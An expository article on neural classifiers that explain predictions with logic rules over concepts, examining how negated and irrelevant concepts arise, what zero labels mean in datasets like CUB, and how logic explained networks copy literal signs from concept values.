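# Negated and irrelevant concepts in neural models that explain themselves with logic rules

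## Concepts, literals and the three roles a concept can play in a rule

Some neural classifiers first predict a list of human-readable properties, or concepts, such as "yellow" or "round", and then predict the class from those concepts. Some of these models also give a logic rule for each decision, such as "yellow and not round, therefore banana". This rule includes "yellow" in positive form, negates "round" and omits "soft", which the model also predicts. Anyone who builds or audits such a model will want to rely on the negation and the omission as much as on the positive mention, but both are harder to check.

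### From input to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-stage design its usual name and notation. The model has the form f(g(x)). The encoder g takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns k numbers, one per concept. The predictor f takes those k numbers and returns the class. The concepts are called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the input. In one of the paper's two applications, g maps a knee X-ray to ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f maps those to a grade of arthritis severity. In the other, g maps a photograph of a bird to 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and f maps those to one of 200 species.

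Training needs examples with both concept labels and a class label. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. Independent training trains f on the annotators' concept labels, while sequential training trains it on the concept values predicted by an already trained g. Joint training trains g and f together, minimising the class error plus a weighted concept error, so the class error can change what g outputs for a concept. On the birds, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of test images, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network without concept training 17.5%. On the X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network.

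The design also allows interventions. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that concept's value and run f again. Koh and colleagues caution that this shows how the model responds to a different concept value, which may be a poor guide to what would happen with a different knee.

Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as f for the X-rays and a single linear layer for the birds, neither of which involves logic. The models that matter for negated and irrelevant concepts replace f with a logic rule or extract one from it.

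### Truth degrees and concept embeddings

In the simplest bottleneck, g gives each concept one number between 0 (false) and 1 (true), its truth degree. The same number can be read in two ways. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoner* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) treats 0.8 for "red" as an 80% probability that the statement "x is red" is true. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) uses fuzzy logic, where 0.8 is the extent to which the statement holds. A mostly yellow fruit, for example, might get 0.8 for "yellow".

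A concept embedding replaces the single number with a vector. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) compute two vectors for every concept and every input, one for when the concept is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻). A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p that the concept is present, and the predictor receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. With p = 0.1, the mixture is one tenth of the "present" vector plus nine tenths of the "absent" one. So the predictor receives a full vector for a false concept rather than a zero, and that vector has as much room for information as the one for a true concept.

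The change was meant to improve accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a test called Dot, in which each of two concepts records whether a hidden vector points the same way as a reference vector. The class depends on whether the two hidden vectors point the same way as each other, so the concepts alone do not determine it. Embedding models beat single-number bottlenecks on Dot by up to 45%. On a task with photographs of celebrities, which had only six concepts for 256 classes, the embedding model even beat a network trained without concepts, by 5%. All the concept-based models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the gain must come from other information in the vectors.

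This also makes the individual dimensions of an embedding hard to interpret. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of an embedding for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5. No one can say what the 2.3 stands for, so a rule about the first dimension of "yellow" would mean nothing to a reader, even if it were short and exact.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that embedding models favour accuracy over interpretability, because the vectors hold a great deal of information about the class that is not part of the concept's meaning. This is usually called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also suggests that embedding models may be less interpretable than models that use a single number per concept. But single numbers can leak too. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two binary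 concepts, with the class defined as "concept 1 or concept 2". When training put little weight on concept accuracy, the values for concept 1 were distributed more like the class than like the concept. Training the concept encoder and the class predictor independently, and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor, prevents this leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, takes the opposite view. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete (a model cannot recognise reptiles well if nobody annotated "scales"), so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy that the model could have gained from the input. On this view, some leakage is benign as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that users cannot fully reconstruct even a leak-free model's reasoning if its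 concept list is incomplete.

Both sides agree that the extra information exists and helps determine predictions, and a rule written in terms of "yellow" and "round" leaves it out. For an audit of rules, this agreement matters more than the dispute. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step from its inputs to the class, as with a linear layer or a logic rule. It has representation interpretability if that step uses only quantities that have a human meaning. Their example is a linear layer whose inputs are the concepts and one extra neuron that encodes the class label. A person can follow the layer's calculation, but the prediction comes from the extra neuron and uses none of the concepts.

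### Literals, "and", "or" and "not"

A literal is a concept or its negation in a rule, such as "yellow" or "not round". In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) take negation to mean that the concept is absent. Their running example is a metallic green bee, which an entomologist recognises by its green head and thorax, the pollen on its hind legs, and the absence of a fuzzy body and of dense hair on the hind legs. Their system illustrates positive literals by highlighting a patch of the photograph. An absent feature has no patch to highlight, so for negated literals the system retrieves a picture of another bee that has the absent feature.

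A conjunction joins literals with "and" (∧) and is true only if every literal in it is true. With ¬ for "not", the banana rule is yellow ∧ ¬round. One conjunction rarely covers a whole class. In an example from *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021), a model might explain a photograph of a face by "nose and lips" and a photograph of a person from behind by "feet and hair and ears". Joining these two conjunctions with "or" (∨) gives a rule for the class "human". A formula that joins conjunctions with "or" is in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

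Combining the rules for single examples into a DNF rule for the class can remove a concept. Suppose one banana yields yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft and another yields yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ ¬soft. Joining these rules with "or" and simplifying gives yellow ∧ ¬round, which no longer contains "soft". But a concept that appears with both signs cannot always be removed. If a class holds when exactly one of two concepts is true, its rule is (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b), which needs both concepts. An auditor who finds a concept both affirmed and negated among the rules for one class has to work out whether it can be removed.

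These definitions assume values of exactly 0 or 1. Neural networks output values in between, and training by gradient descent needs operations that accept them. Graded negation is simple: "not c" has the value 1 − c. For "and" there are two common choices, the minimum of the values and their product. Take a fruit with yellow = 0.9 and round = 0.2, so that "not round" is 0.8:

- The minimum gives the banana rule a value of 0.8.
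- The product gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The gap between the minimum and the product widens as rules get longer. Ten literals at 0.9 each give 0.9 under the minimum but only about 0.35 under the product, so a long rule can fall below a threshold of 0.5 under the product even though each literal is nearly true. Barbiero and colleagues used the minimum in their experiments, while Debot and colleagues use the product.

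Both versions of "and" leave a value unchanged when the other value is 1. A rule-based model can therefore make a concept irrelevant to a rule by replacing its literal with 1, whatever the concept's value. Replacing the literal with 0 would make the whole rule false.

Some simplifications that hold in ordinary logic also fail with graded values. Suppose the same fruit has soft = 0.5. The two longer rules, one with "soft" and one with "not soft", then each score 0.5 under the minimum, and so does their "or", which is the maximum in this version of the logic. The short rule, which is equivalent in ordinary logic, scores 0.8. The two formulas agree again only after the values are rounded to 0 or 1.

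### Positive, negated, irrelevant

Barbiero and colleagues introduced the fruit example, which has three concepts, "soft", "round" and "yellow", and the rule that something is a banana if and only if it is yellow and not round. The rule leaves out "soft" because bananas can be soft or hard. The concepts thus have three different roles in the rule, with "yellow" positive, "round" negated and "soft" irrelevant.

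Debot and colleagues describe a rule entirely by the role of each concept, written as P, N or I. The banana rule over yellow, round and soft is therefore P, N, I. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) uses the same three letters for rules that also define concepts in terms of one another. Three concepts allow 27 such rules, while the 112 bird attributes allow more than 10⁵³, which is too many to list and choose from by hand.

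The role can also be split into two yes-or-no choices. Relevance is whether the rule uses the concept, and sign is whether a relevant concept appears positively or negated. Barbiero and colleagues predict these separately and use "role" only for the sign, which Debot and Marra call "polarity". The sign of an irrelevant concept has no effect, so the two choices yield three roles, not four.

With three concepts there are eight possible fruits, and two of them satisfy the rule:

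| Yellow | Round | Soft | Yellow and not round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **yes** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **yes** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The table shows how to recognise a concept's role from behaviour alone. Changing "soft" never changes the answer. Raising "round" from 0 to 1 can turn a yes into a no but never a no into a yes, while raising "yellow" can only do the opposite. If a fruit is not yellow, changing "round" has no effect because the rule has already failed. Seeing no effect after flipping a concept in one example therefore does not show that the concept is irrelevant to the rule.

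This rule is a toy example, and a yellow courgette also satisfies it. If a model with only these three concepts still reliably distinguished bananas from courgettes, its predictions would have to depend on information that the rule does not show.

### Value, role and evidence

The numbers in such a model make it easy to confuse a concept's value, its role and whether its value is known. The value describes the example, such as whether a fruit is round. The role describes how the rule uses the concept, and whether the value is known depends on the evidence.

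A concept's value doesn't determine its role in a rule. An orange has round = 1, but the banana rule negates "round", so the literal is false and the rule rejects the orange. A firm banana has round = 0 and soft = 0. The zero for "round" helps make the rule true, while the zero for "soft" has no effect on it, and the values alone don't show this difference. The role also depends on the class, since a rule for oranges might well use "round" positively.

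Evidence is easier to overlook because it usually isn't recorded as a separate number. Mirhaji and colleagues come close to recording it. They distinguish a concept's true state from its predicted state, estimate how often each predictor errs in each direction, and use those error rates to score rules. But they still treat every concept as definitely present or absent in every image. Softness is hard to see in a photograph, so an annotator who cannot judge it may well leave a 0. That is harmless for the banana rule. However, if the edge of the photograph cuts off most of a yellow fruit, "round" may get a 0 because nobody can see the outline. Graded negation turns this into 1 − 0 = 1, so it counts in the rule as full support for "banana". Only a negated literal can turn missing information into support in this way. If a positive literal such as "yellow" defaults to 0 for lack of evidence,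 the rule doesn't fire.

Designers assign roles in four main ways: they copy the sign from the concept's own value, predict sign and relevance for each example, store roles in a fixed set of rules, or read them from the signs of a network's weights. Two questions apply to all four. The first is whether giving a concept a role settles what its zero means, since a zero could mean that the concept was checked and found absent, that it was out of view, or that nobody filled in the label. The second is whether the rule explains the prediction or only agrees with an answer the model reached in some other way.

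## Deciding what a zero means before training

A 0 can mean that a concept is absent, that nobody saw or labelled it, or that the question doesn't apply. For example, dermatologists call the pigment network of a skin lesion (a mesh of brown lines) typical or atypical. If a lesion has no network, both concepts get a 0.

If the labels give all three situations the same number, training can't teach a model to tell them apart, and choosing a better rule model afterwards won't help.

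### What a zero does to a score

A linear predictor multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results, so a concept with value 0 contributes nothing. Suppose the score for "banana" is 2·yellow − 2·round − 1, and a positive score means yes. With 0/1 coding, a yellow, round fruit scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and a yellow fruit that isn't round scores 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. A yellow fruit whose outline nobody could see also scores 1, because it too has a 0 for "round".

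The alternative is to code an absent concept as −1, an unseen one as 0 and a present one as +1. The same weights then give three different scores:

| "Round" is | 0/1 coding | −1/0/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| absent | 1 | 3 |
| unseen | 1 | 1 |
| present | −1 | −1 |

The improvement comes entirely from the third value. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that merely recoding 0/1 as −1/+1 makes no difference to the predictors they trained, because the weights can absorb the change. In the fruit example, the recoded score is yellow − round − 1, which still gives 1 when "round" is absent and −1 when it is present. An unseen "round", coded 0, now gives a score of 0. Coding it as 0.5 on the original 0/1 scale has the same effect, since 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Some neural DNF models use −1/+1 inputs, and an auditor who finds them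 still has to check whether any input in the data takes the value in between.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried the three-way coding on CUB, the standard dataset of bird photographs. They predicted the species directly from the human annotations, replacing a label with 0 if the annotator's certainty fell below a threshold. Accuracy was highest, at 37.5%, when they masked nothing or only the least certain labels, and it dropped sharply when they kept only the labels annotators were sure of. Separating "unseen" from "absent" therefore didn't improve the predictions, but it is still worth doing because it changes what an explanation means.

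What a zero means matters more for rules than for linear scores. In the linear score, a 0 for "round" adds nothing, and the fruit is accepted on its colour alone. In the rule yellow ∧ ¬round, the negation turns the same 0 into 1, which fully supports the rule. If "unseen" is coded as 0.5 instead, the negated literal is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With yellow at 0.9, the rule's value is then 0.5 under the minimum and 0.45 under the product, so it no longer clearly fires.

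Several unseen concepts in one rule cause another problem if their values are multiplied. Five negated literals at 0.5 give 0.5 under the minimum but about 0.03 under the product. The lower value looks like strong evidence against the class, even though nobody observed whether the five concepts were present.

### "It is false" and "nobody has shown it"

Logic has two kinds of "not" that match these two readings of a zero. Classical negation means "it is false that the fruit is round", so someone has to know that the fruit isn't round. It also covers every alternative. Pan (2026), in *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation*, contrasts it with opposition. The classical negation of "positive integer" is "non-positive integer", which includes zero, unlike the opposite, "negative integer". In the same way, "not typical" covers both an atypical pigment network and no network at all.

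Default negation comes from logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules. Here "not round" means that the program cannot derive "round" from its facts. Suppose the only fact on record is that the fruit is yellow. The banana rule fires under default negation, but not under classical negation, because no fact establishes that the fruit is not round. If someone later adds the fact that the fruit is round, the program can no longer use default negation to conclude that it is a banana. A conclusion reached under classical negation still holds whatever facts are added.

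A standard example is a bus at a railway crossing. If the driver may cross whenever nothing has shown that a train is coming, the driver can go ahead in thick fog, but if the driver may cross only when it is false that a train is coming, the driver has to look.

Default negation relies on the closed-world assumption, which holds that the record is complete, so anything missing from it is false. A payroll usually meets this condition, since someone who isn't on it isn't an employee, but a doctor's notes may not, since they can omit a symptom because the doctor never checked for it.

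Koh and colleagues made a closed-world assumption for their knee X-rays, though they don't use the term. The study that supplied the images graded joint-space narrowing for everyone, but graded the other features, such as bone spurs, only for participants who had at some point reached at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these features to 0, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming the features were absent.

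This guess is medically plausible, but it had side effects. The concepts could no longer separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight features that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, presumably counting the filled-in zeros as absences. Finally, they rescaled each remaining concept to have an average of 0. This turned the original zeros into negative numbers, so "never assessed" was no longer neutral in a weighted sum but counted as a below-average grade.

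### What the bird labels did with "not visible"

The original CUB annotations record absence and visibility separately. For each photograph, one crowdworker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 to 4. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) lists the levels as not visible, guessing, probably and definitely. If a branch hid the bird's tail, the worker could mark a tail attribute as "absent, not visible".

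Most concept bottleneck models train on a version of the data processed by Koh and colleagues, which drops this information. They replaced the individual labels with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets a 1 for black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes that had a majority in at least 10 species. They didn't use visibility in training, so "not visible" has no fixed value. A crow's hidden wing gets a 1 for "black" and a 0 for "red", like every other crow's wing. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* applies the same processing and trains its rule networks on the resulting attributes, without the images.

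Koh and colleagues did use visibility when they simulated a person correcting the model's concepts. According to their appendix, they set any concept not visible in the image to 0, whatever the species label, although the main text describes leaving such concepts uncorrected. In the models trained sequentially or jointly, setting a bird concept to 0 means moving its raw score to the 5th percentile of its training values. The correction therefore changes the crow's hidden wing, which counted as black in training, to a firm "not black".

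The majority vote adds a fourth meaning of zero, which is that the concept was outvoted. If a third of a species' photographs show a crest, the label for "crest" is 0 for every photograph of that species, including those that clearly show it. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with the original annotations and found that they agree for about 82% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, or roughly one pair in nine overall, the annotator saw the concept but the species label is 0. Keeping only the annotations marked "definitely" raises agreement to just 84%, so careless guessing isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

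A negated literal learned from these labels is thus a statement about the species, such as "birds like this mostly have no crest". The labels also affect which part of the image a model uses. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace each score to its source. With species labels, the patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. Species labels stay the same when the body is out of view, and the head is a good guide to the species, so the model learned to predict body concepts from the head. The test included only concepts that were present, so it does not show which patch such a model uses when it scores a concept as absent.

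The software that loads a dataset can change the meaning of a zero again. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub* loads the CUB bird data for a programming library. An earlier version has an option that gives "not visible" a probability of 0.5 and draws a 0 or a 1 at random each time it loads the image. The later version reads only the 112 yes-or-no labels and has no value for "unknown". Two teams that both report training "on CUB" may therefore have used zeros with different meanings.

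### Recording the difference

The most direct remedy is to add an "unknown" value, or a second column that records whether the annotator could judge the concept. Training can then ignore the unknown labels or give them little weight. In experiments with per-image labels, Saralajew and colleagues weighted errors on "not visible" labels at 0.1, and errors on labels at the three higher levels of certainty at 0.4, 0.75 and 1.

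Weighting limits the damage from bad labels, but it doesn't train the model to indicate when a concept can't be judged from the image. The model will still output a number for that concept, based on whatever else is in the image. A rule that needs a real absence must therefore also require visibility, for example yellow ∧ outline visible ∧ ¬round. This makes "outline visible" a separate concept with its own labels and errors.

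A soft label, such as 0.5 for "cannot tell", fits into an existing 0/1 pipeline more easily. It makes sense if the truth degree is a probability. If the truth degree measures extent, 0.5 already means something an annotator can see, such as "somewhat round". Even as a probability, 0.5 is often a poor guess. In the processed bird data, only about one concept label in ten is positive, so if an annotator knows nothing else about a hidden attribute, 0.1 is a better estimate.

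Soft labels also need a default. In *CUB-S*, Collins, Barker and Espinosa Zarlenga provide soft labels from human annotators for the bird images and treat any attribute an annotator left unticked as 0. An unticked box can mean that the annotator ruled the attribute out, overlooked it or couldn't see that part of the bird.

A third option is to give absence its own label in a set of mutually exclusive labels. Derm7pt, a skin-lesion dataset used in *NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), does this. It labels a lesion's pigment network as absent, typical or atypical, and exactly one of the three gets a 1. A 0 for "typical" then means only that one of the other two labels applies, and the 1 shows which.

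NeRD uses these groups to simplify negations. It learns rules that combine pairs of concepts, such as "a and not b", selects the rules that hold for a given patient and collects the true literals in them. If the collection includes "typical" and "not atypical", NeRD drops "not atypical" because it follows from "typical". If it includes "not typical" and "not atypical", NeRD infers "absent" and adds it as a positive finding. Yang and colleagues turn each patient's remaining findings into a written rationale and fine-tune a vision-language model on these rationales.

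Derm7pt has seven groups with 28 values in total, so every patient has seven 1s and 21 0s, and the 1s imply all of the 0s. The second dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, uses ordinary yes-or-no labels for 32 independent concepts. Its average case has 3 concepts marked 1 and 29 marked 0, and each of those zeros could be a real absence or a gap in the record. NeRD's rationales for Fitzpatrick17k contain on average one positive concept and five negated ones, so they rely mostly on zeros that may not mean the concept was absent.

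Dermatology-trained evaluators who saw only the text matched the correct diagnosis more closely with NeRD's rationales than with lists of every concept. On a scale from −2 to +2, the rationales scored 1.17 and the lists 0.67 for Derm7pt, while for Fitzpatrick17k they scored 0.94 and 0.81. This is weak evidence because there were only five evaluators, with eight cases each. Yang and colleagues also tested the selection of concepts as a whole, without testing the handling of "absent" separately.

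The exclusive group has no value for "could not assess". If someone left all three pigment-network values at 0 because the photograph was blurred, "not typical" and "not atypical" would both count as true, and NeRD's inference step could turn them into a positive finding of "absent". The step is safe only if the group lists every possibility, so a group used with imperfect images needs "could not assess" as a fourth value.

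Other designers make a zero mean "no effect" instead. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) represents each concept by a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present. Training pushes an absent concept's vector towards zero, so it adds nothing to the sum used to compute the output. (In a concept embedding model, an absent concept still has a full vector.) Another training term penalises the model if its output changes when a vector representing presence replaces an absent concept's vector.

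This term penalises the right behaviour when a rule contains negations. If a rule identifies a fruit as yellow and not round, switching "round" on should change the answer, but the term discourages that change. A model that satisfied the term perfectly would treat every absent concept as irrelevant and could never use "not round" as a reason. This does little harm in one of Rountree and colleagues' tasks, flying an aircraft behind another, because the concepts come in exclusive pairs such as "climb" and "dive", so the absence of one means the presence of the other. They also test the method on 112 bird attributes, which are not guaranteed to pair up in this way.

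### Neurons that respond to absence

Ordinary image classifiers learn to use the absence of concepts without any concept labels. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires a negative weight on a detector for the concept and a source of positive activation for that weight to suppress. The banana score has the same structure, with "yellow" as the positive source and "round" as the suppressor.

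Common explanation methods miss such neurons because they can only highlight what is in the image. Hesse and colleagues adapt these methods by explaining a class's score on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is likely to appear, and by searching for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation the most.

To test the idea, Hesse and colleagues took neurons near the output of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each neuron, they pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated it most. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where they were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. The least activating patches were chosen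 for low activation, but a patch that only failed to excite the neuron would have had about the same effect as a random one, so the extra drop is a sign that these patches suppressed the neuron.

The most useful result for anyone who audits rules is a comparison with an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which describes a neuron with a formula such as "a and not b", based on where the neuron is active in labelled images. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the negated concepts, the activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 when they pasted in random patches for the same neurons. The "not" in these formulas described where the neurons were inactive, but adding the negated concepts didn't suppress them, so a negation can fit a network's behaviour without being one of its causes.

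The suppressing patches often came from closely related classes. One neuron that mattered for recognising Border Collies responded negatively to features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues give three examples of this pattern but don't measure how common it is. They suggest that it makes the classifier more robust, since a Border Collie with a partly hidden snout is easier to recognise if no Leonberger features are in view. But the neuron would be just as active if a Leonberger's snout were hidden as if there were none in the image, so in logic programming terms it computes a default negation.

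The last experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They trained a model on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction penalises the model for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected model classified 77% of patch-free test images correctly, but only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalised the patch's influence on the "malignant" output, accuracy on patch-free images rose to 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data. Contrary to their conclusion, this seems to have removed only part of the bias, since the model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one.

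## Taking the sign from the activation: logic explained networks

The simplest way to give a relevant concept a sign is to take it from the concept's value in the example. If a fruit has a value of 0.1 for "round", its rule contains "not round". Logic explained networks (LENs), which Ciravegna and colleagues introduced in 2021 and described again in a 2023 journal version, assign signs this way.

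A LEN is a neural network that takes truth degrees as inputs and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The inputs can be concepts that another network has predicted from an image, or facts already in the data, such as whether a patient has had a stroke. A LEN can be the classifier itself, or it can be trained to imitate another classifier so that its rules describe how that classifier behaves.

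### From a trained network to a rule

The network itself contains no logic. Ciravegna and colleagues get a rule out of it by comparing its inputs with its outputs:

1. Train the network to predict the class from the concept values, with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero.
2. Prune the weakest connections, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.
3. Run the data through the network and round every concept value and every output to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.
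4. For each class, list the rounded values of the remaining concepts next to the rounded prediction, with one row per example. This list is the empirical truth table.
5. For each row with a prediction of 1, join the remaining concepts with "and".
6. Discard duplicates and join the conjunctions with "or" to get the rule for the class.

Step 5 determines the sign of each relevant concept. A concept with value c appears positively if c ≥ 0.5 and negated if c < 0.5.

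Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, where the class holds if exactly one of two concepts is true. Suppose a trained network outputs 1 for the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), which round to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first gives ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ and the second gives c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. Joining them with "or" gives the class rule (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂), which is XOR. Copying the sign works here because flipping either concept in either example would change the output, so both negations are part of the reason for it.

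Unlike a textbook truth table, an empirical truth table has no row for a combination of concept values that never occurs in the data, so the class rule rejects that combination even if the network would accept it. It can also have several rows with the same concept values. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two inputs, (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), that both round to (0, 1). If the network accepts one and rejects the other, no rule over the rounded values can match the network on both.

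The extraction procedure ranks the conjunctions by how many examples they cover and adds them to the class rule one at a time, as long as the rule's accuracy on a validation set improves. This keeps out conjunctions that describe only a few odd examples.

Values of exactly 0.5 are also handled inconsistently. The sign rule makes them positive, but later in the same paper Ciravegna and colleagues count a concept as true only above 0.5. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a LEN to explain classifications of tissue images, negates a concept at exactly 0.5. If a dataset uses 0.5 for "cannot tell", the same unseen concept will be marked present in one implementation and absent in another.

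### What makes a concept relevant

The variants of LEN differ mainly in how they choose the concepts that go into the rule.

The ψ network uses node-level pruning, which limits each neuron's incoming connections, usually to between two and nine, by removing the weakest. A concept is relevant to a class if a path of surviving connections leads from it to that class's output. Every neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so each hidden neuron gets its own formula, and the class rule combines these formulas.

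Network-level pruning, used in the μ network, removes only inputs. For each concept, Ciravegna and colleagues compute the length of the vector of weights leaving it and divide by the largest such length. They drop concepts that score below 0.5. All classes then share one set of concepts, which is a poor fit if different classes depend on different concepts. For tasks with many classes, they therefore train a separate small network for each class.

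Example-level pruning, used in the ReLU network, does not change the network. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 if its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the total. For any one example, the neurons that output 0 contribute nothing, and the rest combine into a single linear function of the concepts, followed by the output activation. The concepts with the largest weights in that function are the relevant ones. Another example may activate other neurons, so its linear function and relevant concepts can differ.

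Barbiero and colleagues designed a fourth variant, which puts an entropy-based layer at the front of the network. The layer has a separate set of weights for each class. For a given class, let γⱼ be the sum of the absolute weights that leave concept j. The layer turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, and then divides by the largest share:

- αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)
- α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / maxₗ αₗ

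The network receives each concept's value multiplied by α̃ⱼ, and the rule includes the concept if α̃ⱼ is at least 0.5. This factor is the concept's softmax weight divided by the largest softmax weight. The division cancels the softmax's sum, so α̃ⱼ = exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), where τ is a temperature the designer chooses. The rule therefore includes a concept if its γ is within about 0.69τ of the largest.

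Suppose γ is 2.0 for "yellow", 1.8 for "round" and 1.2 for "soft", and τ is 0.7, the value Barbiero and colleagues used for birds. The scores are then 1, 0.75 and 0.32, so the rule leaves out "soft". With the same weights and τ = 5, the value they used for handwritten digits, "soft" would score 0.85 and appear in the rule.

Training minimises the usual classification error plus, for each class, λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share and highest if all shares are equal, so the penalty favours rules with few concepts. Barbiero and colleagues compared it with an ordinary penalty on the weights in a toy problem where the class was the XOR of two inputs and a third input was irrelevant. With the ordinary penalty, the third input got a score of about 0.99. The entropy penalty pushed the scores of such irrelevant inputs to zero.

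Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, set out which variants fix relevance in advance:

| Variant | A concept is relevant if | The set of relevant concepts is the same for |
|---|---|---|
| ψ network (node-level) | a path of surviving connections links it to the class output | all examples of a class |
| μ network (network-level) | its outgoing weights are at least half as large as the largest | the whole network, or one class if each class has its own network |
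| Entropy-based layer | α̃ⱼ ≥ 0.5 | all examples of a class |
| ReLU network (example-level) | it has a large weight in the linear function for that example | one example only |

For an audit, the important difference is whether a concept missing from the rule can still affect the prediction. In a μ network, a pruned concept can't, because its connections no longer exist. The entropy-based layer only reduces a concept's value. In the fruit example, "soft" still reaches the network at about a third of its value, so it can change a close decision even though the rule doesn't mention it. In a ReLU network, the full network makes the prediction, and pruning affects only the rule.

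### Copied signs

None of these relevance scores has a direction. The entropy-based layer adds up absolute weights, the μ network uses the length of a vector, and the ψ network treats a concept as relevant if a path exists. The linear function in a ReLU network has positive and negative weights, which indicate whether raising a concept would raise or lower the score for that example. But the extraction uses only the size of these weights and still takes the literal's sign from the concept's value.

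So a LEN learns which concepts are relevant but doesn't learn their signs, which the next approach, the Deep Concept Reasoner, trains a network to predict. In a single example's rule, "not round" means that the network gives weight to "round" and that the value of "round" was below 0.5. It doesn't mean that a round fruit would have been less likely to be classified as a banana. The value may be 0.01 or 0.49, and it may be low because the fruit is long and thin or because its outline wasn't visible.

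Copying the sign also makes the literal true by construction. If someone checks "not round" in a banana's rule and finds that the banana isn't round, this confirms the concept value but is no evidence for the rule, which could never have contained a false literal.

The problem is easiest to see in text, where most words are missing from most documents. In *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*, Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) used LENs to predict the tags of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. One question asked which .NET collection to use for adding several objects at once. The network correctly tagged it with the language C#, and the extracted rule was ¬C# ∧ .NET. The word "C#" was relevant because the network had learned that it is strong evidence for the tag, but the rule negated it because the question didn't contain it. The rule therefore gives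 the absence of "C#" as a reason for the tag, although the network predicted the tag despite that absence.

Such mistakes are harder to spot when the reader doesn't already know the answer. Ciravegna and colleagues trained μ networks on data from intensive-care patients and list some of the best rules. One rule predicts death for patients with a stroke, high age and *no* atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Another μ network, trained on the same data to imitate a different classifier, predicts death for patients with a stroke, atrial fibrillation, a severity score that is *not* high and a weight that is *not* normal. The two rules use atrial fibrillation with opposite signs, and it is hard to see why its absence, or a less severe condition on admission, would make death more likely. A plausible explanation is that these negations only describe what was common among the patients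 for whom the networks predicted death.

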